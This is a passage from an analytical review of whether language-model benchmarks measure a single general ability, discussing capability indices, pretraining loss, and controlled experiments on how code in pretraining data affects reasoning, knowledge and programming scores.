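where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* is a slope that also belongs to the benchmark. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit better scores 88% and a model two units better scores 98%, so the curve flattens as models approach a perfect score.

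Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They used a computer to adjust the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula reproduced the known scores as closely as possible. The missing combinations matter little because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of theirs.

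The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both using WinoGrande. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and a gain of ten points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

This method is closely related to the one-factor equation. When each score is replaced with its log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)), the formula becomes *αC* − *αD*, and *α* corresponds to the loading. The method therefore also predicts the results of ablations. If a new data mixture raises a model's capability by 0.2 and changes nothing else, a model that scored 50% on two benchmarks with slopes of 2 and 1 should now score about 60% and 55% on them, respectively. Using log-odds also reduces the linear version's problems near the ends of a benchmark's scale.

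### What one number can predict

Benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, and sometimes within months. Early models all score close to zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent ones all score close to perfect on WinoGrande. Researchers therefore can't use either benchmark to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025, but they can use a common scale across benchmarks.

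Estimated capability can also predict a model's time horizon, which isn't a benchmark score in the usual sense. The evaluation organization METR estimates this horizon as the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the same task. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with a known time horizon, then tested it on the other 40%. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance (an *R*² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with each rise of about 0.19 units of capability.

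These results are the best reason to take a single number seriously. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, combining them shouldn't give a better prediction than most of them give separately. The one-number formula also reproduces the benchmark scores quite well, with an average *R*² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula was fitted to those same scores.

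Forecasting has also worked reasonably well. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and a straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's capability. The error probably arose because developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

None of these researchers believes that one number captures everything. Ho and colleagues write that AI capabilities plainly can't be reduced to a single number and that they chose one for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models did roughly the opposite. The number also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its weight, even though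 the questions would be the same.

Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can get a low general index despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a general index of 155 performs in mathematics like one with an index of 160. Researchers would look for this kind of difference after changing a model's training data.

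### Loss as a measure of general intelligence

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) offers an explanation of why a general ability should exist, which correlations between benchmarks don't provide. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that today's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should mean more intelligence, whatever the task. Pachocki proposes that developers track perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and writes that such a measure could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

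One problem with using loss to measure general ability is that loss depends on what the model has to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That could reflect a jump in general ability, but adding more code to the pretraining data would probably also lower this loss, even if the model got no better at anything else. Using loss on code to measure general ability therefore assumes that the two are related, which is what code ablations are meant to test.

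Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies with the loss curve of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but compares loss with a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130. The Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the following figures for four OpenAI models.

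| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores 12 points below o3. The pattern is milder for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. The main reason is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. oaoage also reports Kaplan's concern that developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the evaluation.

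Anthropic uses a single scale for overall capability, but plans to combine it with measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two sensible candidates for the single number can rank the same models differently, which is awkward for the theory of one general ability. A defender of the theory can reply that pretraining creates the ability and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use it. That may be true, but benchmark scores would then depend on at least two things.

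### How a shared budget can produce a general factor

The main objection to all this evidence is that released models differ in much more than their data. A company that spends more can usually afford a bigger model, more training tokens, better data and more testing, which raise all of its model's scores.

A small example shows how a shared budget can make two skills correlate highly even if each depends on its own training data. Suppose that every model has two skills:

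mathematics = *B* + *M*
reading = *B* + *R*

*B* depends on the developer's budget, *M* on the mathematics data and *R* on the reading data. The three terms vary independently across models, with a variance of 4 for *B* and 1 each for *M* and *R*. Each skill then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The skills share only *B*, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. If two standardized scores correlate at 0.8, the first component has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the second 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the first accounts for 1.8 / 2 = 90% of the total. Anyone who saw this result would probably conclude that the two tests measure nearly the same thing.

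Now a developer keeps the budget fixed and adds mathematics data, which raises *M* by 1. Mathematics improves by 1 point, or 0.45 standard deviations (1 / √5), and reading doesn't change. Someone who relied on the correlation would have expected reading to improve by 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 standard deviations. Released models that score 0.45 standard deviations higher in mathematics do score that much higher in reading, on average, but this developer changed a term that the two skills don't share. Raising *B* by 1 instead would have improved both skills by 0.45 standard deviations.

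An index that averages the two standardized scores rises by 0.22 even when only mathematics has improved, which could be mistaken for a modest gain in general ability.

A defender of one general ability might argue that *B* is that ability, since a bigger budget may well give a model better machinery for every task. The example allows for this, but even if *B* is a real ability inside the models, adding the mathematics data does not change it. We cannot tell from a correlation of 0.8 whether a general ability exists, or whether a particular kind of data improves it.

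The budget term has counterparts in the real data, including model size and training computation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score, or 0.62 using ranks, so size accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the variance. But size is only part of the budget, and they had no usable figures for the amount or quality of training data. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability grows roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation.

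### Release dates and the "fall of G"

Differences in release date affect correlations in much the same way as differences in spending. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from a long period will tend to correlate more highly with each other. The models with METR time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. The medians of 0.68 and 0.79 are partly due to the spread of release dates.

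Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to measure how much of the general factor is due to progress over time. The full dataset has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer calls the first principal component *G*. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove that trend, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analyzed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Krakauer also separately analyzed models released within the same short period.

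| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Share of variance in *G* |
|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The result supports the one-ability view more than the title suggests. With the trend removed, all ten correlations stayed positive and their mean fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Krakauer also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large the components would be by chance. In every analysis with enough models for this check, including those of single periods, the first component was clearly larger than expected by chance and the second was not. Progress over time therefore can't fully explain the general factor.

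But budgets can still affect scores after the effect of release dates is removed. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day, and the large one tends to score higher on every benchmark. The remaining 77% could still come mostly from differences in spending.

By the "fall of *G*", Krakauer means that the share of the differences between models that one number can describe dropped from 92% to 77% between the two periods. Models' average score on the benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, and the general factor remained the largest component by far. Krakauer's explanation is that companies all followed the same recipe of bigger models and more data until early 2024, then began to specialize in different ways, for example by training models for code or for long reasoning. On four of the benchmarks, the share falls further, to 64%, for models released from September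 2024 onward.

The evidence for the drop is weak. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97. The 64% figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is too few for the shuffling check, and Krakauer treats it as purely descriptive. When Krakauer pooled the models, adding them in order of release, the first component on those four benchmarks never fell below 90% of the variance.

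*G* could also have shrunk because the later models differed less in overall strength, even if nobody had specialized. In the two-skill example, reducing the variance of the budget term from 4 to 1 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 and the first component's share from 90% to 75%, although the data terms vary as much as before.

Krakauer's 90% and Ilić and Gignac's 66% can't be compared directly because they come from different calculations. A principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test, while a factor includes only the variance the tests share. In the two-skill example, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but a common factor with equal loadings would account for only 80%.

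### A useful summary that isn't a cause

Defenders of a single number can reasonably answer the budget objection by saying that most uses of the number don't require it to be a cause. They can accept that the one-factor equation describes benchmark scores while doubting that its factor causes them, just as Krakauer separates "psychometric" from "psychological" *g* in people.

A consumer price index works in the same way. The prices of bread, rent and fuel often rise together, so the index is useful for comparing years. A subsidy for bread lowers the price of bread directly, and the index falls as a result. A buyer choosing between two released models, or a government tracking the pace of progress, can use a capability index without knowing why the scores agree. The prediction of time horizons is just as accurate if the agreement comes entirely from budgets.

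This reply works, but a factor that is only a summary gives no reason to expect better data in one field to improve performance in another, which is the claim that matters most for training data. A developer who adds mathematics data and sees the index rise would have to check the separate scores to find out whether anything except mathematics improved. The strong correlation between mathematics and programming benchmarks wouldn't help, since it could come from companies investing in both.

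The reply also implies a limit on the forecasts. A summary predicts well while developers keep changing the same things together, as they did when bigger models usually came with more data of every kind, but it predicts less reliably once they start to change one thing at a time. In the table of OpenAI models, for example, loss and capability had both been improving for years, but then o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. A new pretraining mixture could similarly raise scores on one benchmark without raising them on another, and the correlations among older models would not predict this.

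## The case that code data helps far beyond programming

The most thorough experiment supporting broad benefits from code data is by Aryabumi and colleagues, who conclude that code improves a model's reasoning, factual knowledge and writing as well as its programming. Many developers already believed something like this, though at first they had little evidence.

### Where the belief came from

In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot published an online essay on the origins of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. According to Petty and colleagues, they speculated that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between two generations of these models, especially in step-by-step reasoning. They could only compare finished models, and code was probably not the only difference. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a summary of the essay,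 points out that the newer code model very likely didn't start from the original GPT-3. Yao Fu (2024) later called the idea a hypothesis.

Later comparisons of finished models had mixed results. Petty and colleagues mention one in which models trained on code were better at keeping track of entities, and another in which training on code didn't improve performance on tasks from cognitive psychology.

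In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two language models of the same size. One was PanGu, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 100 GB of text. They trained the other on similar text plus about 50 GB of Python code, and it did better on all their reasoning tests. Petty and colleagues object that it was also trained on far more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion, and that some design and training settings differed.

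The conference version of the paper (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this objection with a third model trained on 50 GB of extra text instead of code.

| Accuracy (%) | Original text | With 50 GB more text | With 50 GB of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 36.36 | 40.90 |
| Law | 27.00 | 27.20 | 28.70 |
| Science | 45.93 | 45.96 | 46.06 |
| Analogies | 32.24 | 32.54 | 36.12 |
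| Questions about code | 47.02 | 46.69 | 50.50 |

The extra text made almost no difference, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gains. The models still differ in other ways, including vocabulary size, which is 130,044 tokens for the code model and 40,000 for the text model.

Some of the gains are also tiny. All the logic scores are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and that the code model got one more right. Ma and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but one more correct answer out of 22 isn't strong evidence of better logic. The 3.9-point gain on analogies is more convincing.

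The code model mostly did worse on tests that require less reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.6 points on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On DuReader, where a model has to find answers in a document, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Ma and colleagues wrote in the preprint that code had "little negative impact" on such tasks. In the conference version, they wrote that it may hurt in most cases, although the abstract still describes almost no negative transfer.

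### Four ways to use 400 billion tokens

Aryabumi and colleagues controlled the number of tokens much more carefully. Their 64 models had either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. The main comparison is between four of the smaller models, each trained on 400 billion tokens:

- The text-only model saw no code beyond what the filters missed.
- The balanced model saw equal amounts of text and code throughout.
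- The balanced-then-text model saw an equal mixture for the first 200 billion tokens, then a mixture of 90% text and 10% code.
- The code-then-text model saw only code for the first 200 billion tokens, a fifth of it markup such as web pages, then the same 90% text and 10% code.

The table gives their average scores on the reasoning, knowledge and programming benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming |
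|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Balanced | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Balanced-then-text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Code-then-text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The main result is that, in relative terms, balanced-then-text scores 8.2% higher than text-only on reasoning and 4.2% higher on knowledge. Its programming score is 12 times as high. Code-then-text has a larger gain in reasoning, 8.8%.

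Perhaps the most surprising result is that the code-then-text model matched the text-only model's knowledge scores with less than half as much text. It also scored higher than the balanced model, which had seen slightly more text but had code mixed in until the end of training. Replacing text with code therefore seems to reduce knowledge much less when most of the text comes last. Experiments that keep the mixture constant may overestimate how much knowledge a developer has to give up to include code.

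The paper gives conflicting figures for code-then-text's performance on knowledge. In the main text, balanced-then-text beats code-then-text by 21% and text-only by 4.1%, which would put code-then-text 14% below text-only (1.041 / 1.21 = 0.86). But code-then-text and text-only both score 9.5 in the appendix table, and in the preprint Aryabumi and colleagues describe the two models' performance on knowledge as the same. Other comparisons in the main text also agree with the table, so the 21% is probably a mistake.

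A more serious problem is that the text-only model was trained in one long run, while the two best models had two shorter ones. None of the four models had two runs of text, so part of the gain could come from restarting training rather than from code. The reasoning average also didn't rise with more training on the balanced mixture. The balanced-then-text model scored 52.0 after its first 200 billion tokens, all from that mixture, and the balanced model scored 51.8 after 400 billion. If doubling the data doesn't raise this average, a 4-point difference between models is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

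Aryabumi and colleagues tested writing by asking another language model, Command-R+, to choose between two models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts. The code-then-text model won 53.3% of its comparisons with the text-only model, or about 107 wins to 93. A fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the writing result is weak evidence for or against code.

Larger models partly followed the same pattern. At 2.8 billion parameters, code-then-text and balanced-then-text beat the balanced model by 6.9% and 6.1% on the average of reasoning and knowledge, but their programming scores were 43% and 46% lower. All three models had trained on code, so the comparison is about when to use code rather than whether to. In the preprint, Aryabumi and colleagues wrote that their findings should hold for still larger models, but the conference version leaves out that prediction.

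### From no code to nothing but code

In a separate experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. Each model's mixture stayed constant throughout training, so the order of the data doesn't complicate the results.

The 3.4% gain in reasoning at 25% code was the largest at any share. Reasoning held up until 75% code and then dropped quickly. With all code, it was 18.3% below the model trained without code. The loss in knowledge grew from 3.4% at 25% code to 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. The last drop is to be expected, since source files contain few of the facts that TriviaQA tests.

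Programming scores rose as the share of code increased. Aryabumi and colleagues call the rise linear, but it can only be linear from 25% code onward. The model without code scored zero, and the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the model with 25% code. Going from no code to 25% therefore raised the score nearly twice as much as each later increase of 25 percentage points did on average.

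These results differ greatly from the headline result, in which every category improved. Even at 25% code, reasoning and knowledge moved in opposite directions. A single ability that contributes positively to both can't produce that pattern, although both changes are small enough that one might be random variation.

The larger shares of code give a stronger test of whether code affects reasoning and programming only through one ability. Reasoning rose by 3.4% at 25% code but fell by 18.3% at 100%, while programming rose 2.6 times as much at 100% as at 25%. If both scores rose in proportion to one ability, reasoning should have risen by 2.6 × 3.4% = 8.8% at 100% code. Using standard deviations instead of percentages wouldn't change this conclusion, because the conversion would multiply both reasoning effects by the same number. A curved relationship between ability and scores couldn't explain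 the fall either, because two scores that rise with the same ability can't move in opposite directions.

The experiment counts strongly against the idea that data affects benchmarks only through general ability. But it isn't a formal proportionality test, because it uses category averages and doesn't estimate noise. A model trained only on code is also an extreme case that no developer of a general model would choose.

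It doesn't refute Aryabumi and colleagues, whose claim that code helps far beyond programming is about how many kinds of task benefit. They don't estimate a general factor or predict that gains will follow its loadings, and they discuss the trade-off between programming and language tasks. They recommend training on an equal mixture of code and text at first, less code later, and some code in the final phase. Code can be worth including for a wide range of tasks even if it improves them for several different reasons.

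### Markup, notebooks and synthetic code

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested which kinds of code help most. They began with a model trained on 200 billion tokens of code from the web, then replaced a small part of that code with other data.

| Replacement | Share of tokens | Change in reasoning | Change in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-style languages | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| Code-adjacent data | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
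| Synthetic code | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The markup was mostly Markdown, a simple document format, along with web pages and configuration files. The code-adjacent data came in equal parts from GitHub discussions of software problems, the Q&A site StackExchange, and notebooks, so most of it mixed code and text. Zhao and colleagues argue that such material should be counted separately from standalone code, which affects how to interpret the evidence on code as a whole.

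The synthetic code consisted of Python programming problems with formally verified solutions. It contained only 3.2 billion tokens, so filling 10% of the token budget must have meant repeating the dataset about six times. Aryabumi and colleagues attribute the large gains to the data's quality and recommend using more of it. The dataset is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check its contents.

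The synthetic data's similarity to the benchmarks, as well as its quality, could explain the programming gain. Both programming benchmarks are in Python, but only 9.6% of the documents in the web code are. Adding 10% synthetic Python would roughly double the language's share, and its problems probably look more like the benchmark questions than ordinary source files do. Aryabumi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why markup and code-adjacent data lowered the programming score.

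The gains in reasoning may have a similarly simple cause. Training only on code provides little ordinary English, and all three replacements probably contain more of it. A model that learned to understand the questions better would score higher even if its reasoning hadn't improved.

If that explanation is right, the gain should be smaller for a model that has also seen plenty of text, and it was. When Aryabumi and colleagues added synthetic code to the balanced-then-text recipe, reasoning improved by only 2%, or about 1 point, while programming still improved by 35%. The synthetic data clearly helped with Python, but the evidence that it improved reasoning in general is much weaker. The paper doesn't report knowledge scores for these experiments, so we don't know how the synthetic code affected knowledge.

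### Code at the end of training

In the final phase of pretraining, often called cooldown, training makes progressively smaller adjustments to the model. For this phase, Aryabumi and colleagues trained the balanced-then-text model on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics, instructions and, in one version, 20% code.

When the final phase included code, it raised reasoning by 3.6%, knowledge by 10.1% and programming by 20%. Without code, it raised knowledge by 3.1% and did not raise the other two. This is some of the best evidence for a broad benefit, because both versions started from the same model and used the same number of tokens. Knowledge improved more with code even though the code replaced some of the other data. In absolute terms, including code added about 1.9 points to reasoning, 0.7 to knowledge and 1 to programming.

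The version with code also did better on writing, but this result is again uncertain. It won 52.3% of its comparisons with the model from before the final phase, while the version without code won 48.2%. Some of the new training data appears to come from Dolly, the collection of instructions that the 200 test prompts also came from, which could have helped both versions.

The comparison changes when all four models from the main experiment get a final training phase with code. Each pair of scores in this table shows results before and after that phase.

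| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Balanced | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Balanced-then-text | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| Code-then-text | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

Balanced-then-text is still the best at reasoning, but its lead over text-only shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.8, and it's now slightly behind on knowledge. Code-then-text falls behind text-only on both. In judged comparisons of writing, balanced-then-text beat text-only 37.7% of the time, lost about 34% and tied the rest. The balanced model lost slightly more often than it won.

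By this point the "text-only" model had seen 8 billion tokens of code, and supporters of code could credit that code for its improvement. Its programming score of 4.4 supports them, since the code-then-text model had scored about the same before the final phase, after 220 billion tokens of code. Perhaps a little code at the right time teaches a small model most of what it can learn from code, and the same could be true of reasoning.

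But the final phase also added mathematics, instructions and better text. The only model that Aryabumi and colleagues gave a final phase without code had already seen a lot of code, so we can't tell how such a phase would have affected the text-only model. Either way, the headline gain of 8.2% in reasoning mostly disappears in the finished models. Based on these scores, a developer who already plans a final phase with some code has little reason to expect much better reasoning from using code earlier as well.

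### What percentages and averages hide

Balanced-then-text gained 4.0 points over text-only in reasoning, 0.4 in knowledge and 4.4 in programming. The twelvefold gain in programming is about the same size in points as the 8.2% gain in reasoning. It looks much larger in relative terms because text-only could barely write a working function. The 4.2% gain in knowledge means four more correct answers per thousand questions.

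Percentages can also make a gain look too small. Most of the reasoning benchmarks offer two to four answer choices, so random guessing would probably score between 35% and 40%. The text-only model scored 9 to 14 points above that, so a gain of 4 points is large compared with that margin.

Averaging points across categories has the opposite problem from averaging percentages, because the same percentage change counts for more in the category with higher scores. Aryabumi and colleagues recommend 25% code as the best share for reasoning and knowledge combined, but reasoning scores are about five times as high as knowledge scores. If we apply the percentage changes at 25% code to the text-only model's scores in the main experiment, reasoning rises by 1.7 points and knowledge falls by 0.3. The average rises by 0.7 points, even though the two percentage changes cancel exactly. A developer who cares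 mainly about facts might reasonably prefer less code.

The reasoning category combines 11 quite different benchmarks. It has fewer for the small models, because Aryabumi and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which some model did no better than chance. A gain of 4 points could mean a similar improvement on all the benchmarks or a big jump on a few. The appendix mostly gives category averages, so it doesn't show which.

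The appendix reports only one benchmark separately, a set of school word problems called GSM8K. Models trained on code at any stage did better than a model trained on none, and the best, trained on code at every stage, scored 4.12% against 2.9%. This is a relative gain of 42%, but on the test's 1,319 problems it means about 54 correct answers instead of 38, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce. The result is consistent with code helping with arithmetic, but models this small can solve very few of the problems.

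*The Magic Correlations* (2026) shows more clearly what an average can conceal. It compares nine data mixtures in which code makes up 25%, 35% or 45% of the tokens, and reports the correlation between the share of code and the score on each benchmark. The results below are for one-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks that Aryabumi and colleagues count as reasoning.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Correlation with share of code |
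|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | −0.94 |
| PIQA | Physical tasks | −0.77 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.35 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 0.51 |

The average of these four could stay almost the same while two of them got steadily worse. *The Magic Correlations* suggests that code contains few descriptions of physical events, so models trained on more of it learn less about how the physical world works. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the two declines are much more certain than the two improvements. The correlations don't measure how large the changes are, and the paper warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

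## The case that data effects follow the kind of task

Such mixed results may also mean that training data teaches particular operations, such as recalling a fact or keeping track of nested brackets. New data would then raise scores only on benchmarks that require the operations it exercises. This view is compatible with the correlations among finished models, but it predicts that they won't hold when a developer changes only the data.

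### Choosing data to suit one benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this prediction directly. The Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of one benchmark, kept the top 10%, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. They did this for ten benchmarks separately and then for all ten together. They also removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

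| Data chosen to resemble | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | PIQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 | 25.3 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 | 15.6 | 82.0 | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 82.6 | 53.5 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 59.9 | 40.4 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the best model was the one trained on data chosen for that benchmark. On the tenth, LAMBADA, the model trained on data chosen for it came second by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. The model trained on HellaSwag-like text was the best at everyday scenes, but on MMLU it barely beat the 25% expected from random guessing.

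Across the ten models with a single target, scores on PIQA and TriviaQA correlate at −0.72. If the choice of data affected scores only through one ability, the models should come in roughly the same order on every benchmark. Ilić and Gignac found only positive correlations among released models, but these ten models have the same size and the same number of training tokens, so differences in size or training tokens can't make their scores rise and fall together.

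The same work also contains evidence for broader benefits. When the researchers chose documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks, the model still averaged 65.0% on the original ten after 1.4 trillion tokens, against 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Going from one target benchmark to five brought no improvement, but each group of targets added after that helped. So data can be useful well beyond the tasks it was chosen for, as long as those tasks are diverse enough.

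Even this gain was uneven. MMLU rose by 8.5 points compared with unfiltered text, while HellaSwag fell by 2.2 and PIQA by 1.3. Supporters of the task view would say that 39 benchmarks cover more operations than five.

A result involving DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated school problems, is harder for them to explain. In the shorter runs, choosing web pages that resembled these problems raised the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 60.4%, although none of the ten is mainly a mathematics test. Choosing pages that resembled GitHub code lowered it to 52.3%. The pages only resembled these sources, and those that look like school problems may mostly be good explanations in question-and-answer form. Still, simply matching the subject of the data to the subject of the test wouldn't have predicted the gain.

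Experiments with artificial data isolate single operations more cleanly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of program-generated sequences improve different algorithmic skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, the best starting data for finding an item in a long input was a simulation of a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first. Sequences of correctly nested brackets were the best starting data for addition, with 16 types of bracket, and for sorting, with eight.

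That work also combined layers from two models trained on different kinds of sequence. The attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, came from one model, and the layers that process each position separately came from the other. The combined model did well on all four tasks in the comparison, whereas every model trained on a single kind of sequence was weak on at least one. We would expect this if the two kinds of data had taught different things. But the tasks are tiny and artificial, and real code probably exercises many operations at once.

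### Varying code with and without removing text

Petty and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on real code. They trained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of text from C4 and code from public GitHub repositories, using five random seeds for each mixture. In the fixed-budget design, code made up between 0% and 90% of the 132 billion tokens. In the additive design, the controls were text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens.

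For three datasets, they trained these models further on examples of the task (fine-tuning), then tested them on new combinations of familiar pieces. They also tested the models on BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, with no fine-tuning and without the tasks about code.

In two of the fine-tuning datasets, COGS and COGS-vf, the model translates English into formal logic, with a simpler output format in COGS-vf. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes an expression that identifies the action, the eater and the thing eaten. The easier test cases put a known word in a new role, for example by making "hedgehog" the subject when it had only been an object in training. The harder ones put a known structure in a new place, for example by attaching a phrase like "on the mat" to a subject instead of an object. In the third dataset, the model turns active English sentences into passive ones.

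For each task, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as the share of code rose. A slope of 0.147 means that the fitted score rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. In the additive design, code never exceeded half the data, so the fitted change within the experiment is at most half as large.

| Task | Slope, fixed budget | Slope, additive | Slope, extra text instead of code |
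|---|---|---|---|
| English to logic (COGS-vf), harder cases | 0.147 | 0.165 | −0.048 |
| English to logic (COGS-vf), easier cases | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Active to passive English | −0.416 | −0.263 | −0.193 |
| Arithmetic, one digit | 0.062 | 0.172 | not reported |
| Arithmetic, five digits | 0.121 | 0.397 | not reported |
| General knowledge | −0.084 | −0.097 | not reported |
| Shared word parts (common morpheme) | −0.093 | −0.049 | not reported |
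| Reasoning about fantasy scenarios | −0.047 | −0.062 | not reported |
| Implied meaning (implicatures) | −0.013 | 0.006 | not reported |

On the easier logic cases, extra text helped as much as extra code, so the gain in the additive design probably comes from longer training. On the harder cases, extra text didn't help. According to the fitted line, a model trained on half code scores about 25% on these cases, compared with 15% for a model trained on the same number of tokens of text. On the original COGS, scores on the harder cases stayed near zero regardless of the training data, so they provide little evidence about the effect of code.

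Arithmetic scores improved more on problems with longer numbers. In the fixed-budget design, scores peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data, then tended to fall. The additive design stops where this decline begins, which explains part of the difference between the two columns for arithmetic. Longer training may explain another part, but we can't tell how much without control slopes.

It's also unclear how much arithmetic the models learned. One question, 68,824 times 42,716, has seven answer choices, including "banana" and "house". A model could improve on such questions without being able to multiply, by rejecting the words or the numbers with far too many digits. Fixed-budget models without code scored about 25% on five-digit problems, so small gains of that kind would show up clearly.

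### The losses, and how certain they are

Training on code made models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that code teaches composition in general. Like the logic datasets, the task requires the model to handle known pieces in new arrangements, but its output is ordinary English. Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps with composition only when the output is code-like.

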